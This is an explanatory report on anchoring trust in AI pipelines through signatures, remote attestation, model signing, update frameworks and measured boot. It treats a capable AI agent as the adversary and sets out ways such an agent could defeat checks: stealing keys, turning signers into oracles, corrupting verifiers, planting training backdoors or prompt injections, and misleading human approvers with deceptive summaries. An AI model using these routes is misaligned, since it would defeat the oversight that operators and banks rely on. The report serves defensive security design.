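# Where to Anchor Trust in AI Outputs and Actions: At Generation, at Packaging or at the Consumer

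## What it means to anchor trust in a pipeline

A trust anchor is a key, device or party that a checker accepts without further proof and bases all its other checks on. Every web browser ships with a list of them. AI systems need them too, because the text, code and commands a model produces pass through several machines and organisations, any of which can alter, replace or mislabel the output before anyone relies on it. Engineers can add a check at almost any point, such as when a developer publishes the model, when a server loads it, when it generates an answer, or just before somebody uses the answer. The cryptography is much the same at each point, but the points differ greatly in what a passing check implies and how hard the check is to cheat, especially when the AI system itself is the attacker.

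### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. Changing a single character changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same digest, so the digest can stand in for the file. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest whether the input is a one-line patch or a model of several hundred gigabytes.

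A digital signature uses two keys, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that the owner publishes. Signing software computes the digest of a message and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone who has the public key can then confirm that the private key was used to sign exactly those bytes. The signature doesn't hide the message or show whether the message is true.

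A public key is only a long number, so somebody has to connect it to a name. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certification authority, that a given key belongs to a given company, person or machine. Anyone who relies on the certificate must also trust the authority. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) pointed out in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, a theory of how one computer establishes who sent it a request, that an authority able to certify keys for a name can certify a key of its own under that name. The authority can therefore impersonate anyone it certifies.

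Signatures also reduce what the recipient has to trust. A signed file can sit on a hostile server and cross a hostile network, and the recipient can still verify where it came from. Whoever controls the network can delay or withhold the file, but any alteration makes signature verification fail.

An attestation is a statement about an artifact, a machine or an event, signed so that others can verify it. Certificates are attestations, and so are signed provenance records, which describe where an artifact came from and how it was made.

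### One patch, six stages

A bank might get its payment software from an outside supplier. The supplier runs a coding agent, which is an AI model with tools for editing files and running commands. The agent receives a bug report and writes a patch. A build service compiles the patch into a package, the bank installs it, and an agent at the bank uses the updated software to send a payment. A check could be added at any of the six stages between the model's developer and the payment.

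1. Model packaging: the developer releases the model's weights and supporting files, and can sign them.
2. Loading: the supplier's server reads those files and starts the model. It can first record a measurement, a hash of what it is about to run.
3. Generation: the model produces the patch. The deployer runtime, the ordinary software that passes inputs to the model and releases its outputs, can sign the bytes on their way out.
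4. Output packaging: the build service turns the patch into something installable and can attach a provenance record.
5. Acceptance: the bank, which is the consumer here, decides whether to install. It can verify signatures, run tests, or have an engineer read the code.
6. Action: the bank's agent asks for a transfer, and a gate in front of the ledger can demand authorisation for that particular payment.

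A check at one stage doesn't carry over to the next. The developer's signature on the weights can be valid while the patch contains a back door, because the signature covers the files and the patch did not exist when the developer signed them. In *AI Identity*, a survey of identity standards for AI agents, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) found the same gap in every authentication mechanism they examined. Each one authenticates a container, such as a token or a certificate, but does not verify the content, which includes the weights, the instructions and the intent behind the next step. An agent with valid credentials can read a web page with hostile instructions planted in it (a prompt injection) and then act outside its mandate.

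### Who vouches for a machine

The usual vocabulary for checks on remote machines comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. Its January 2023 document *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines roles without prescribing a protocol, and these roles fit the supplier's server well.

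The server is the attester, the machine being checked. It produces evidence, a set of claims about itself such as measurements of the software it loaded. A verifier appraises the evidence and issues a result, and the relying party, here the bank, acts on that result. The bank could also be the verifier. The verifier needs outside help because a digest is meaningless on its own. An endorser, typically the hardware manufacturer, vouches that the server's signing key is in genuine hardware and that the hardware collects claims properly. A reference value provider supplies the measurements to expect from a good machine. Somebody also has to write the policy for what counts as a match.

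The verifier stores the endorser's key as a trust anchor, and the bank stores the verifier's. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, which is a choice one party makes about another system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of that system. Adding a key to the list of trust anchors is a choice to trust the system and doesn't change how trustworthy it is.

Evidence also goes stale. A report signed last month may describe the server as it was before a break-in, and an attacker can replay it. The architecture offers three remedies. The attester can include a signed timestamp, but this requires a trustworthy clock. Many trusted execution environments (hardware-isolated areas that protect running code from the rest of the machine) don't have one. The verifier can send a nonce, an unpredictable number that the attester must include in what it signs. Or a distributor can broadcast epoch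 identifiers, markers that attesters copy into their evidence to place it in the current period. The nonce is the simplest, but it proves only that the signing happened after the verifier sent the number. The signed values may date from the last boot. A machine can also change the instant after it signs, so fresh evidence reduces the time in which a change could go unnoticed but can't eliminate it.

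### The witness and the suspect

Birkholz and colleagues divide the attester into a target environment and an attesting environment that collects claims about it. Some form of isolation keeps the target from tampering with the attesting environment. In a layered system, each layer measures the next one before starting it, so normally no layer reports on itself.

Most records of what AI agents do lack this division. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, considers a signed, append-only log of an agent's actions, with the authorisation and outcome of each. Such a log is useful to an auditor, but every field comes from the software whose integrity is in doubt. If someone had swapped the model or switched off a safety filter, the log could still be complete, well-formed and correctly signed. Sokolov compares this with aviation, where the crew writes the logbook,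 but the manufacturer seals the flight recorder and an independent investigator opens it. Agent Cards, the files in which agents advertise their skills and operator to one another under Google's A2A protocol, have the same weakness. Otsuka and colleagues note that no third party confirms what a card contains. Signing the card ties it to a publisher, who can still write anything in it.

Sokolov proposes binding each log entry to a hardware-signed report of what the machine loaded. In a small trial, a changed model measurement produced a mismatch even though the log showed a properly authorised action, and a forged outcome attached to a genuine report failed verification. The trial used an emulated security chip and a stand-in digest in place of a real model file, so it demonstrates the protocol but does not test real hardware. Sokolov acknowledges that the remedy "moves the trust question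 rather than dissolving it", since the bank must now trust the hardware vendor and the verifier's independence.

That objection applies to every check in the pipeline. Some moves are still worth making, and telling them apart takes a yardstick.

### The assumption set

Security engineers have long used the idea of a trusted computing base. Lampson and colleagues define it as the small amount of software and hardware that security depends on, as distinct from the much larger amount that can misbehave without harm. They also give a logic for working out what belongs in it, based on the relation "speaks for", written ⇒. If A ⇒ B, then whenever A says something, we can treat it as though B had said it. A second rule governs delegation: if A′ ⇒ A, and A′ says that B ⇒ A, then B ⇒ A.

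For example, a patch arrives at the bank signed with key K. The bank already believes that the certification authority's key speaks for the supplier, and a certificate signed with that key states that K ⇒ Supplier. The bank concludes by the delegation rule that K speaks for the supplier. Since K signed "this is the patch", the supplier says "this is the patch".

The derivation stops there. Its steps relied on the authority's honesty, the secrecy of K and the correctness of the bank's own checking code, but no step establishes that the patch is harmless. To conclude that, the bank needs a further premise that what the supplier releases is good. If an AI agent wrote the patch and nobody else read it, that premise is about the agent.

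The yardstick generalises this exercise. It belongs to no standard:

> For a check V and a claim C, list the smallest set of components whose good behaviour makes "V accepts" imply C.

This is the assumption set. "Smallest" means that dropping any member breaks the implication. It matters whether the agent can reach any member, by reading its secrets, changing its code or inputs, or persuading it, and whether C is the claim the consumer needs. Moving a check to another stage may remove a reachable member or only replace one member with another. A replacement helps when the new member is out of the agent's reach.

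Which components must behave correctly depends on the claim as much as on the mechanism. Lampson and colleagues describe an offline authority that issues long-lived certificates and an online service that countersigns them for short periods. Trusting that a key was properly granted requires only the authority to behave correctly, because the online service cannot grant a key by itself. But trusting that nobody has since revoked the key requires both to behave correctly, because either can make a revoked key still appear valid.

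There can also be more than one smallest set, which is how redundancy helps. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, studied records of one company's agent delegating work to another company's agent. When only the receiving company signed the record, anyone who stole its key could forge a delegation from anyone. When both companies had to sign, the verifier rejected the same forgery, and an attacker would have needed both keys.

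Now the patch. The bank needs to know that it fixes the reported bug and does nothing else. Four possible checks compare as follows.

| Check | What a pass implies | What has to behave | Can the coding agent reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent signs its own patch | The agent wrote this in answer to the bug report | The agent, its key, the bank's verifier | Yes, the agent is a member |
| The supplier's runtime signs what it releases | The supplier released these bytes | The runtime, its key, the registry of admitted suppliers, the verifier | Yes, if it can run commands under the runtime's account |
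| The runtime signs, and hardware attests which runtime the server loaded | The expected runtime released these bytes | The chip and its maker, the reference values, the verifier, and the runtime's own code | Mainly through a flaw in the runtime or the verifier |
| The bank tests and reviews the patch | The patch passed these tests and a reviewer found no harm | The tests, the test machine, the reviewer | In part: the patch runs on the test machine, and the reviewer may read the agent's explanation |

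Liu and Yu propose moving the signature from the agent to the runtime. The agent holds no key and fills in none of the signed fields, so the claim "the supplier released these bytes" stays true whatever the agent writes. That claim now depends on trusting the runtime instead of the agent. But a coding agent runs commands, and if the runtime and its key share a user account with the agent's tools, the agent can reach them and the bank has gained no protection against it. The bank does gain protection if the runtime and key are on a separate machine that the agent can't log in to.

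Hardware attestation improves on this by making a replaced runtime detectable. The runtime's code is still in the set, because a measurement identifies the program the server loaded but doesn't show that the program resists attack.

But the second question matters more than the first. None of the three signature checks supports the claim the bank needs, however well they keep the agent out. Liu and Yu state that if a trusted runtime signs output that an attacker directed, the record accurately attests that the runtime signed it. Only the bank's own testing and review examine what the patch does, and they rest on the least firm assumptions of the four checks.

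### Five routes for the agent

The adversary in all this is a capable agent, one able to find and exploit software flaws, use stolen credentials and persuade people or other models. It has five ways into an assumption set:

1. Take the key: copy the private key and sign anything.
2. Use the signer as an oracle: induce a legitimate signer to sign chosen content, without ever holding the key.
3. Corrupt what the signer sees: feed it false files, logs or measurements, so that it honestly signs a falsehood.
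4. Corrupt the verifier: alter its code, policy, reference values or trust anchors until it accepts bad evidence.
5. Mislead the approver: persuade the person or model with the final say.

Taking the key is often the easiest of the five routes, because operators hand credentials over. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, the secret strings that give a program access to a service. Locking the key inside a chip closes this route but leaves the other four open.

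A runtime that signs every output is a signing oracle by design. This becomes dangerous when the bank's installer treats the signature as approval, though it is harmless as long as everyone takes the signature to mean "we released this". The classic form of the problem is the confused deputy, a program with legitimate privileges that hostile input directs at the wrong target.

Hardware doesn't settle what the signer sees either. Birkholz and colleagues note that a Trusted Platform Module, the security chip in many computers, collects no claims itself and depends on another component to supply values. They also warn that anyone who can modify the verifier's policies or reference values defeats the process. They add that an attacker who tampers with epoch identifiers can keep every participant in a chosen epoch, so that the verifier accepts old evidence as new.

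Misleading the approver leaves no cryptographic trace. Suppose the bank's payment gate requires a clerk to confirm each transfer, and the clerk sees a one-line summary that the agent wrote. If the summary is misleading, the clerk can approve a transfer to the wrong account even though the clerk's key is safe, the signature is valid, and the verifier works correctly.

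## Signing models and the files they load

The supplier's coding agent runs on a model that the supplier probably downloaded from a hub, a public website where developers share models. The best-known hub, Hugging Face, hosted more than 590,000 models when *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared it with three older software registries. An attacker who breaks into the hub can swap one model for another. In *Position*, a paper on the supply chain of open models, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) count such swaps among the main risks and note that attackers have already exploited some of the risks they describe. If the developer signed the model before uploading it, the supplier can detect a swap without trusting the hub.

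### From a folder of files to one signature

A model is a folder that holds the weights (often split over several files), a configuration file with the dimensions of the network, a tokenizer that cuts text into the units the model reads, and usually a template that wraps each message in the expected formatting. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a common format for signing such folders, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) and described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025).

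1. The signing tool computes a digest of every file. It can hash pieces of a very large file in parallel.
2. It writes each file's path and digest into a list, the manifest, in a fixed layout so that the same folder always yields the same bytes.
3. It signs the manifest once.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the details needed for verification in a separate small file, which the developer publishes next to the model. The model's own files don't change.
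5. Before loading the model, the supplier's tool confirms that the signer is one the supplier accepts, verifies the signature, recomputes every digest and compares it with the manifest. One mismatch fails the whole model.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates signing a small IBM model and then deleting its configuration file. Verification fails even though the weights are unchanged.

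A single signature over all the files matters because, if the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine genuine files from different releases into a model that nobody tested. Signing only the weights is worse, because it leaves the templates and metadata around the model unprotected. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) presents an attack through these files, which publishers commonly leave out of the signature and keep editing afterwards. Signing the entire bundle and verifying it at inference time blocks the attack, but open hubs rarely do this because their users treat templates as code to adapt.

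*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because a signature made at publication can't be used to detect changes an insider made in between. For the same reason, it recommends that consumers verify the model twice, after downloading it and again just before loading it from disk into memory. Each verification requires reading the whole model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that hashing time on an ordinary processor grows in proportion to model size and that the largest models exceed a terabyte, which makes checking at every stage impractical for many operators. It proposes hashing on the graphics processors that run the model.

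### Long-lived keys and keyless signing

With OMS, a developer can sign models using a bare key pair, a self-signed certificate, or a certificate from a company or public authority. In each case the developer has to guard a private key for months or years, and anyone who copies it can sign models until somebody notices.

Sigstore, an open-source signing service, removes the need for a long-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how a training job signs a model. The job logs in to an identity provider, such as GitHub or the company's own login system, and receives an identity token. It creates a new key pair and presents the token to Sigstore's certification authority, Fulcio. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to that identity for just long enough to sign one model. The job signs the manifest, and the signature and certificate go into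 Sigstore's transparency log, Rekor, which anyone can read and nobody should be able to rewrite. The signature file includes a proof that the entry is in the log. The entry's timestamp lets the supplier confirm a year later that the signing took place while the certificate was valid. The job can discard the private key immediately after signing.

An attacker who can no longer steal the key can still steal a login. Anyone who takes the identity token from a build job, or the password of the person who releases models, can obtain a genuine certificate. The defence is the public log, which reveals the misuse only after the fact. In Sigstore's example, a rogue insider tries to release a model in the company's name. The signature passes verification only if it is in the log, where the company can see it. Somebody still has to check the log, and Red Hat's documentation for its own build of the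 signing tool, PyPI's *rh model signing*, advises developers to monitor it for their own identity. An agent with a stolen login would have until the next check to get its model installed.

With keyless signing, the claim "this identity signed this model" therefore depends on the identity provider, Fulcio, the log, the developer's control of its account, and the supplier's copy of Sigstore's public keys. The supplier also has to specify which identity it expects, because anyone can open an account and sign a malicious model with it, and the signature will be valid for that account. The log doesn't record how the model was distributed. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that a file uploaded to two registries has the same signature in both, so a consumer can't tell from the signature which registry supplied the copy.

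### Who signs and who verifies

NVIDIA was the first large publisher to sign its models routinely. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, it has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025. NVIDIA signs each model just before publication, so the signature can't expose earlier tampering. Users who follow the instructions also download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate from the same NGC service. Someone who controlled that service could replace all three, so the check protects users much better if they obtained the certificate earlier and kept it.

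IBM signs all the Granite 4.0 models it publishes on Hugging Face. For Granite 4.2 and earlier, users verify a keyless signature against an IBM identity. According to IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security*, users of Granite 5.0 and later verify a certificate chain that ends at DigiCert, a commercial authority, and compare three certificate fingerprints with those on IBM's website. The comparison is easy to skip but essential, because the chain alone shows only that DigiCert vouched for the signer, who might not be IBM. These signatures don't need an entry in Sigstore's log, so IBM has given up the public record that would expose misuse of its key. IBM still calls model signing experimental, and Red Hat's build of the signing tool was a "Tech Preview" when PyPI listed its 1.0.1 release in April 2026.

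OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's model hub, signs each model during upload with the uploader's Kaggle identity. The uploader does nothing extra, so far more models would be signed. But this also makes the hub a signing oracle, because an agent that has taken over a developer's account can upload any model and receive a valid signature in the developer's name.

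Few figures show how widely model signing is used. *Client statistics*, a page on Sigstore's wiki, reports that Rekor was receiving about 20 million entries a week in late 2025, but these cover all kinds of software. DepScope's *model-signing* listed 1,584 downloads a week for the model-signing tool itself in April 2026. That is tiny compared with the hubs' traffic, though download counts don't measure verifications and may miss companies that use internal copies. Sigstore can't count verifications either, because a verifier can do nearly all its work offline.

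Part of the reluctance is practical. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports interviews with 17 industry experts about Sigstore. Some liked its transparency log, while others worried about it. One doubted that the public service could handle the number of signatures a large company needs, and others wanted to sign and verify on networks with no internet connection, which can't reach the public log.

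### The file that people run

Even a supplier that verifies every signature may be running a file the developer never signed. Full-size models need expensive hardware, so many people run quantized versions, which store each weight in fewer bits. A third party usually makes and uploads these. The quantized file has different bytes, so the developer's signature doesn't apply to it.

The third party could sign its own quantized file, but Liu and Tsai (2026) explain in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest quantizer can put a back door in the file and still sign it validly. To tie the file to the developer's weights, somebody has to repeat the quantization and get exactly the same bytes.

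Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for running models locally. Of the 198 that contained usable files, none recorded enough about how its file was made for an outsider to repeat the process with confidence. This is partly because GGUF has no field for the missing information, though a patient verifier can sometimes guess it. Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories. They reproduced one using only the published descriptions, and seven on standard x86 processors after adding two details.

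One of those details was the exact format used for each part of the network, and the other was a compiler setting. Some processors can fuse a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once instead of twice. The tiny difference can change the scale that the quantizer uses for a block of weights, and therefore the stored bytes. Turning the fusion off gave identical files on the two platforms tested, with no measurable loss of quality. So the obstacle is mostly record-keeping. Until publishers keep those records, a cautious supplier can download the signed weights and quantize them itself.

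### Old files with valid signatures

A signature establishes that the files come from the signer and haven't changed since they were signed (integrity). The supplier also needs to know that this is the release it should be running today (freshness) and that the files are fit to rely on (trustworthy content). In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) treat these three properties as separate layers of security and test each one.

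Suppose the model's developer finds that version 3 readily follows instructions planted in web pages, and releases version 4 to fix this. An attacker who controls the supplier's download server can keep offering version 3 with its genuine signature. Moving a victim back to an older release is a rollback attack, and withholding a newer one is a freeze attack. An OMS manifest is a list of digests, so it doesn't protect against either attack. A log timestamp shows when the developer signed version 3 but not that version 4 exists.

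The Update Framework (TUF), a design for secure software updates, deals with both by dividing the signing among four roles:

- The root role lists the keys for all the roles. Its own keys stay offline, and several holders have to sign together.
- The targets role signs the digests of the files on offer.
- The snapshot role signs the current version number of the targets list, so that an attacker can't combine old and new lists.
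- The timestamp role signs a short notice identifying the latest snapshot, and renews it often because it soon expires.

A client fetches the timestamp first and follows it to the snapshot, the targets list and finally the file. It records the version numbers it has seen and rejects anything lower, which prevents rollback. If an attacker withholds updates, the client detects the problem when its timestamp expires. Separating the roles also limits the damage from a stolen key. The timestamp key has to be online, where an agent is most likely to reach it, but a thief could only use it to hide updates, not to introduce a new file. According to its *Security model*, Sigstore uses TUF to distribute its own public keys.

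This protection depends on the client's stored version number and its clock. A newly installed machine has no earlier version number to compare against, and an attacker who can reset the stored number or set back the clock can make the client accept old releases.

### The knowledge-pack experiment

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured what these extra checks add. They used an offline Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, running small open models that answer questions from a local library. The computer receives new knowledge in "knowledge packs", each containing text passages, a search index and a signed manifest of hashes. The original pack had 950 passages from 28 Wikipedia articles.

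The study tested two verifiers on nine attacks on the update process and one pack with poisoned content. One verifier checked only the signature and the hashes. The other, a layered verifier, also required a sequence number higher than the installed pack's, an unexpired date, an unrevoked signing key, and compatibility with the device's search model.

| Property at stake | Packs | Signature and hashes only | Layered verifier |
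|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Unknown signer; altered passage; index from another build | Rejected all 3 | Rejected all 3 |
| Freshness, revocation and compatibility | Older pack; current pack issued again; expired pack; revoked key; revoked key under the current key's name; wrong search model | Accepted all 6 | Rejected all 6 |
| Trustworthy content | False passages signed with the current key | Accepted | Accepted |

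The layered checks added almost no time to verification, which took about 4.5 milliseconds with or without them. But they are easy to get wrong. The first version of the layered verifier accepted a signature from any key in its store but checked revocation using the key name given in the manifest, so a signature from a revoked key could pass if the manifest named the current key. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the flaw in review, fixed it and repeated the tests. They did not test what happens when an attacker resets the stored sequence number.

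To make the poisoned pack, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis picked 30 questions that a 3-billion-parameter model had answered correctly. For each question, they wrote five short passages that restated it and asserted a wrong answer. They added these 150 passages to the library and signed the result with the publisher's real key. Correct answers fell from 30 to zero. The model gave the planted answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15 and gave some other answer to one.

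Later checks on the answers rejected only one of the 14 planted answers. One check blocks a question when no passage in the library is similar enough to it, but the false passages repeated the question and so scored higher than genuine ones usually do. Another uses a small language model to judge whether a passage supports the answer, and the false passages did support the false answers. The one rejection came from a check that the answer's words appear in a retrieved passage.

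The test favoured the attacker in some ways. The false passages made up about 14% of the new library and filled nearly every slot in the model's context, and a human editor might have spotted their repetitive form. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact rate, because every check compared either the answer with the library or the library with its signature, and none tested whether the library was accurate. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis conclude that the publisher has to examine the content before signing it.

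### Backdoors learned in training

A model's weights are harder to examine than text because they are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from them what the model will do in every situation. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and then does what the attacker trained it to do.

A small number of poisoned training documents can plant a backdoor in a model. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a study in which they trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents pairing a trigger phrase with gibberish. About 250 of these documents were enough to make a model of any of these sizes produce gibberish when the trigger appeared in a prompt, although the largest model had trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.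 Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models impractical to poison. Producing gibberish is a mild form of sabotage, and the study did not establish that 250 documents would be enough for a subtler behaviour or a much larger model.

A signature can't expose such a backdoor because the poisoned documents shape the weights during training, before the developer hashes and signs them. The supplier can then confirm only that it received the weights the developer signed, which already contain the backdoor. This can happen even when the developer is honest and its key is safe. An AI agent that helps collect training data could plant a backdoor this way without access to the key.

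Repeating the quantization doesn't help either. Liu and Tsai point out that an attacker can craft the full-size weights so that an honest quantizer turns them into a harmful model. Anyone who repeats the process will reproduce the harmful file.

Signed records of the training data offer a partial answer. CoSAI suggests that developers sign a model's digest along with claims about how they made the model and how it performed in tests. A consumer who later learns that a dataset was poisoned can use these claims to find the models trained on it. Each claim still has the form "as attested by identity A", so its value depends on A's honesty and on whether A knew about the poisoning.

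### Signed skills

Agents also load skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for a particular kind of task, such as filing an expense report. A skill influences what the agent reads and which tools it calls, so a malicious one amounts to a prompt injection that persists across tasks. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) argues that a program should treat even a signed skill as untrusted code, because the signature shows only that someone endorsed the skill at some point.

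Metere's proposal adds a level of verification to each signed manifest: unverified, declared, tested or formal. While an unverified skill is in use, a person must approve every action that the system can't undo. If a trusted signer has examined the skill and declared what it may do, those actions no longer need approval. Higher levels require adversarial tests or a machine-checked proof. Version numbers block the replay of old skills, and the agent can't edit a skill or raise its level during a session. This last rule is meant to stop an agent from writing a skill for itself and then relying on it. Metere outlines a test of the scheme but reports no results. The proposal also assumes that the attacker has neither the operator's signing key nor control of the program that enforces the rules, though a capable agent would try to get both.

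### The case for signing anyway

Signing removes the need to trust the hub, its mirrors and the network if the developer signs with its own key and the supplier already knows which key or identity to expect. Breaking into a hub is a realistic goal for an agent that exploits software flaws, and one break-in could reach thousands of users. Not having to trust the hub is therefore a real improvement, though signing doesn't make the model itself any safer.

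Signing also lets developers withdraw a bad model. When a developer learns that a release has a backdoor, the digest identifies which files to remove, even if people have renamed them. Consumers can block that digest, or stop accepting a key or identity that an attacker has used. This works only if the notice reaches them. A machine that never checks for updates will keep running the bad release, whose signature is still valid.

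The supplier gets these benefits only if its own verifier works, and the verifier often runs on the same server as the coding agent. An agent with administrator rights on that server could add a signer to the accepted list, switch off the check, or alter the weights after the check but before they are loaded. Measuring the model at load time is meant to narrow the gap between the check and the load.

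## Secure boot and measured boot

The tool that hashes a model at load time is a file on the server's disk that an administrator can replace. An earlier program therefore has to check the tool, another has to check that program, and so on back to the firmware, the built-in software that runs when the power comes on. Ordinary computers already use two designs for such chains. In secure boot, each stage verifies the signature on the next stage and halts if verification fails. In measured boot, each stage records a hash of the next stage and runs it regardless, and a remote party judges the record later.

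Many computers use both secure boot and measured boot. Secure boot can keep bad code from running, but its decision depends on lists stored on the machine under attack. Measured boot doesn't block anything by itself, but it allows the verifier to be on another machine, with a policy that nobody on the measured machine can edit.

### The keys in the firmware

UEFI is the standard for firmware on PCs and most servers, and UEFI Secure Boot is its signature check. Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* describes a hierarchy of four stores:

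- The Platform Key (PK) usually belongs to the hardware manufacturer and controls changes to the next store.
- The Key Exchange Keys (KEKs) belong to Microsoft and sometimes to the manufacturer. Any holder can update the two lists below.
- The allowed list (DB) contains certificates and hashes of software that may run before the operating system starts.
- The forbidden list (DBX) contains certificates and hashes that the firmware must reject, even if their signatures are valid.

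When the supplier's server starts, the firmware checks the boot loader, the small program that starts the operating system, against both lists. The boot loader then checks the kernel, the operating system's core. The claim "only approved code ran during start-up" is true only if the firmware works correctly and the holders of the PK and KEKs protect their private keys. It also requires every program that an allowed signer has ever signed to be either free of exploitable flaws or on the forbidden list, which is very hard to achieve.

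### A record that later code can't erase

Measured boot keeps its record in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), in small memories called platform configuration registers. Software can't write a value of its choice to a register. It can only "extend" the register with a measurement m:

> new value = H(old value ‖ m)

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ joins the two values end to end. Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers* that nobody can remove a measurement afterwards, because the hash is one-way.

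In a toy version that can be worked by hand, the register holds two digits and starts at 00. Instead of using a real hash, each step joins the register and the measurement into a four-digit number, divides it by 97 and keeps the remainder. The measurements are 12 for the firmware, 34 for the boot loader and 56 for the kernel, while a tampered boot loader gives 35.

| Step | Genuine chain | Same parts, kernel before loader | Tampered loader |
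|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| First measurement | 0012 → 12 | 0012 → 12 | 0012 → 12 |
| Second measurement | 1234 → 70 | 1256 → 92 | 1235 → 71 |
| Third measurement | 7056 → 72 | 9234 → 19 | 7156 → 75 |

The genuine chain ends at 72. The same three measurements in a different order end at 19, because each result goes into the next calculation. A verifier that compares the final value with 72 therefore detects a change in order as well as a change in content.

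In the last column, the firmware measures the tampered loader before running it, so the register already holds 71 when the loader gets control. To hide, the loader would have to find a measurement that turns 71 into 72. This is easy with the toy hash, where 53 works because 7153 leaves a remainder of 72. With SHA-256, the best known method is guessing, which would take about 2<sup>256</sup> attempts. The loader can't reset the register either, because boot registers return to their starting value only when the machine restarts, and then the firmware measures everything again.

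The tampered loader can still record false measurements of the software that runs after it. It could start a modified kernel but extend the register with 56, the measurement of the genuine one. A verifier that finds one bad entry should therefore disregard every later entry.

You can't tell from a final value of 75 which part changed, so the machine also keeps an event log that lists each measurement in order. The verifier requests a quote, which is a report of the register values signed with a key inside the TPM. The verifier then repeats the calculation from the log and compares the result with the quote. The log can sit on an ordinary disk because the values won't match if someone has edited it. But nothing measures the first code to run, so the verifier has to trust that code, along with the TPM and its manufacturer.

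### Extending the chain to the model

The register rule works for any file, so the chain can continue past the kernel, with the kernel measuring the deployer runtime and the runtime measuring the model. Sokolov points to two existing tools. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture hashes files as the system uses them and extends a register with each hash. The open-source system Keylime repeatedly collects quotes from servers and compares them with reference values.

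On the supplier's server, the runtime would read the weights, configuration, tokenizer and template into memory, hash them there, and extend a register with the hashes before generating anything. Hashing the copy in memory leaves no time between the check and the load for someone to change the files. The reference value can come from the developer's signed manifest, whose signature establishes which model the developer released. The quote is evidence that this server loaded that model.

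Many deployments skip this last link, so their quotes identify the operating system and perhaps the runtime but not the model. The supplier could then run a cheaper or altered model and every quote would still match. Even when a deployment includes the link, the model's entry is only as reliable as the runtime that recorded it. A flawed runtime, or one that an agent has modified in memory, can record the approved model and load another.

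### Binding an action to the machine's state

In a 2026 experiment, Sokolov connected such a record to a particular action by an agent. A program called swtpm emulated the TPM on one workstation, and a simulated boot extended registers 0 to 3. Register 3 held a digest that stood in for the model. Sokolov then made a synthetic record of an authorised action, hashed its outcome with a fresh nonce from the verifier, and put the hash in the quote's field for outside data. The TPM's signature therefore covered the register values, the outcome and the nonce.

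| Case | What changed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing: expected registers, fresh nonce | Attested |
| B | A different digest in the model's register | Contested: valid signature, but the registers don't match |
| C | The quote from case A, replayed against a new nonce | Expired |
| Binding test | A forged outcome presented with the quote from case A | Rejected |

Case B is the one that an auditor reading only the agent's log would miss.

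Sokolov gives four caveats besides the emulated TPM. The verifier was a minimal stand-in that did not check the manufacturer's endorsements. The action record was synthetic. The mapping from the verdicts to the draft internet standards for attestation results is provisional. Each verdict had only one test. Case C, for example, covered a replayed quote but not an expired endorsement.

By design, the TPM signs whatever outcome digest the software submits. The binding test can therefore detect an outcome that was swapped after the quote was created, but not a false outcome that a compromised runtime submitted in the first place.

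The quote also doesn't prove that the model produced the outcome. An auditor could run the model again on the same input to check, but the output might differ because models usually choose words partly at random. Sokolov explains that the machine would also have to record the sampling settings and the random number generator's state. Even then, the auditor would need numerical software and hardware that behave the same way, because parallel processors can add numbers in different orders and round differently.

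### PKfail: a test key at the root

In July 2024 the security firm Binarly disclosed that many products had shipped with a Platform Key meant only for testing. American Megatrends International (AMI) writes base firmware that many computer makers adapt. It supplied test keys for development, which each maker was supposed to replace with its own key before selling products. CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) explains that no automatic safeguard enforced the replacement, although many of the certificates had names containing "DO NOT TRUST". The firmware looks up keys in its own store and does not check the certificate's name.

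The private half of one AMI test key then leaked from a company that developed firmware for several device makers. Anyone with that key and administrator rights on an affected machine could install a new KEK and use it to add their own certificate to the allowed list. They could then boot malicious code with Secure Boot still on and every signature verifying.

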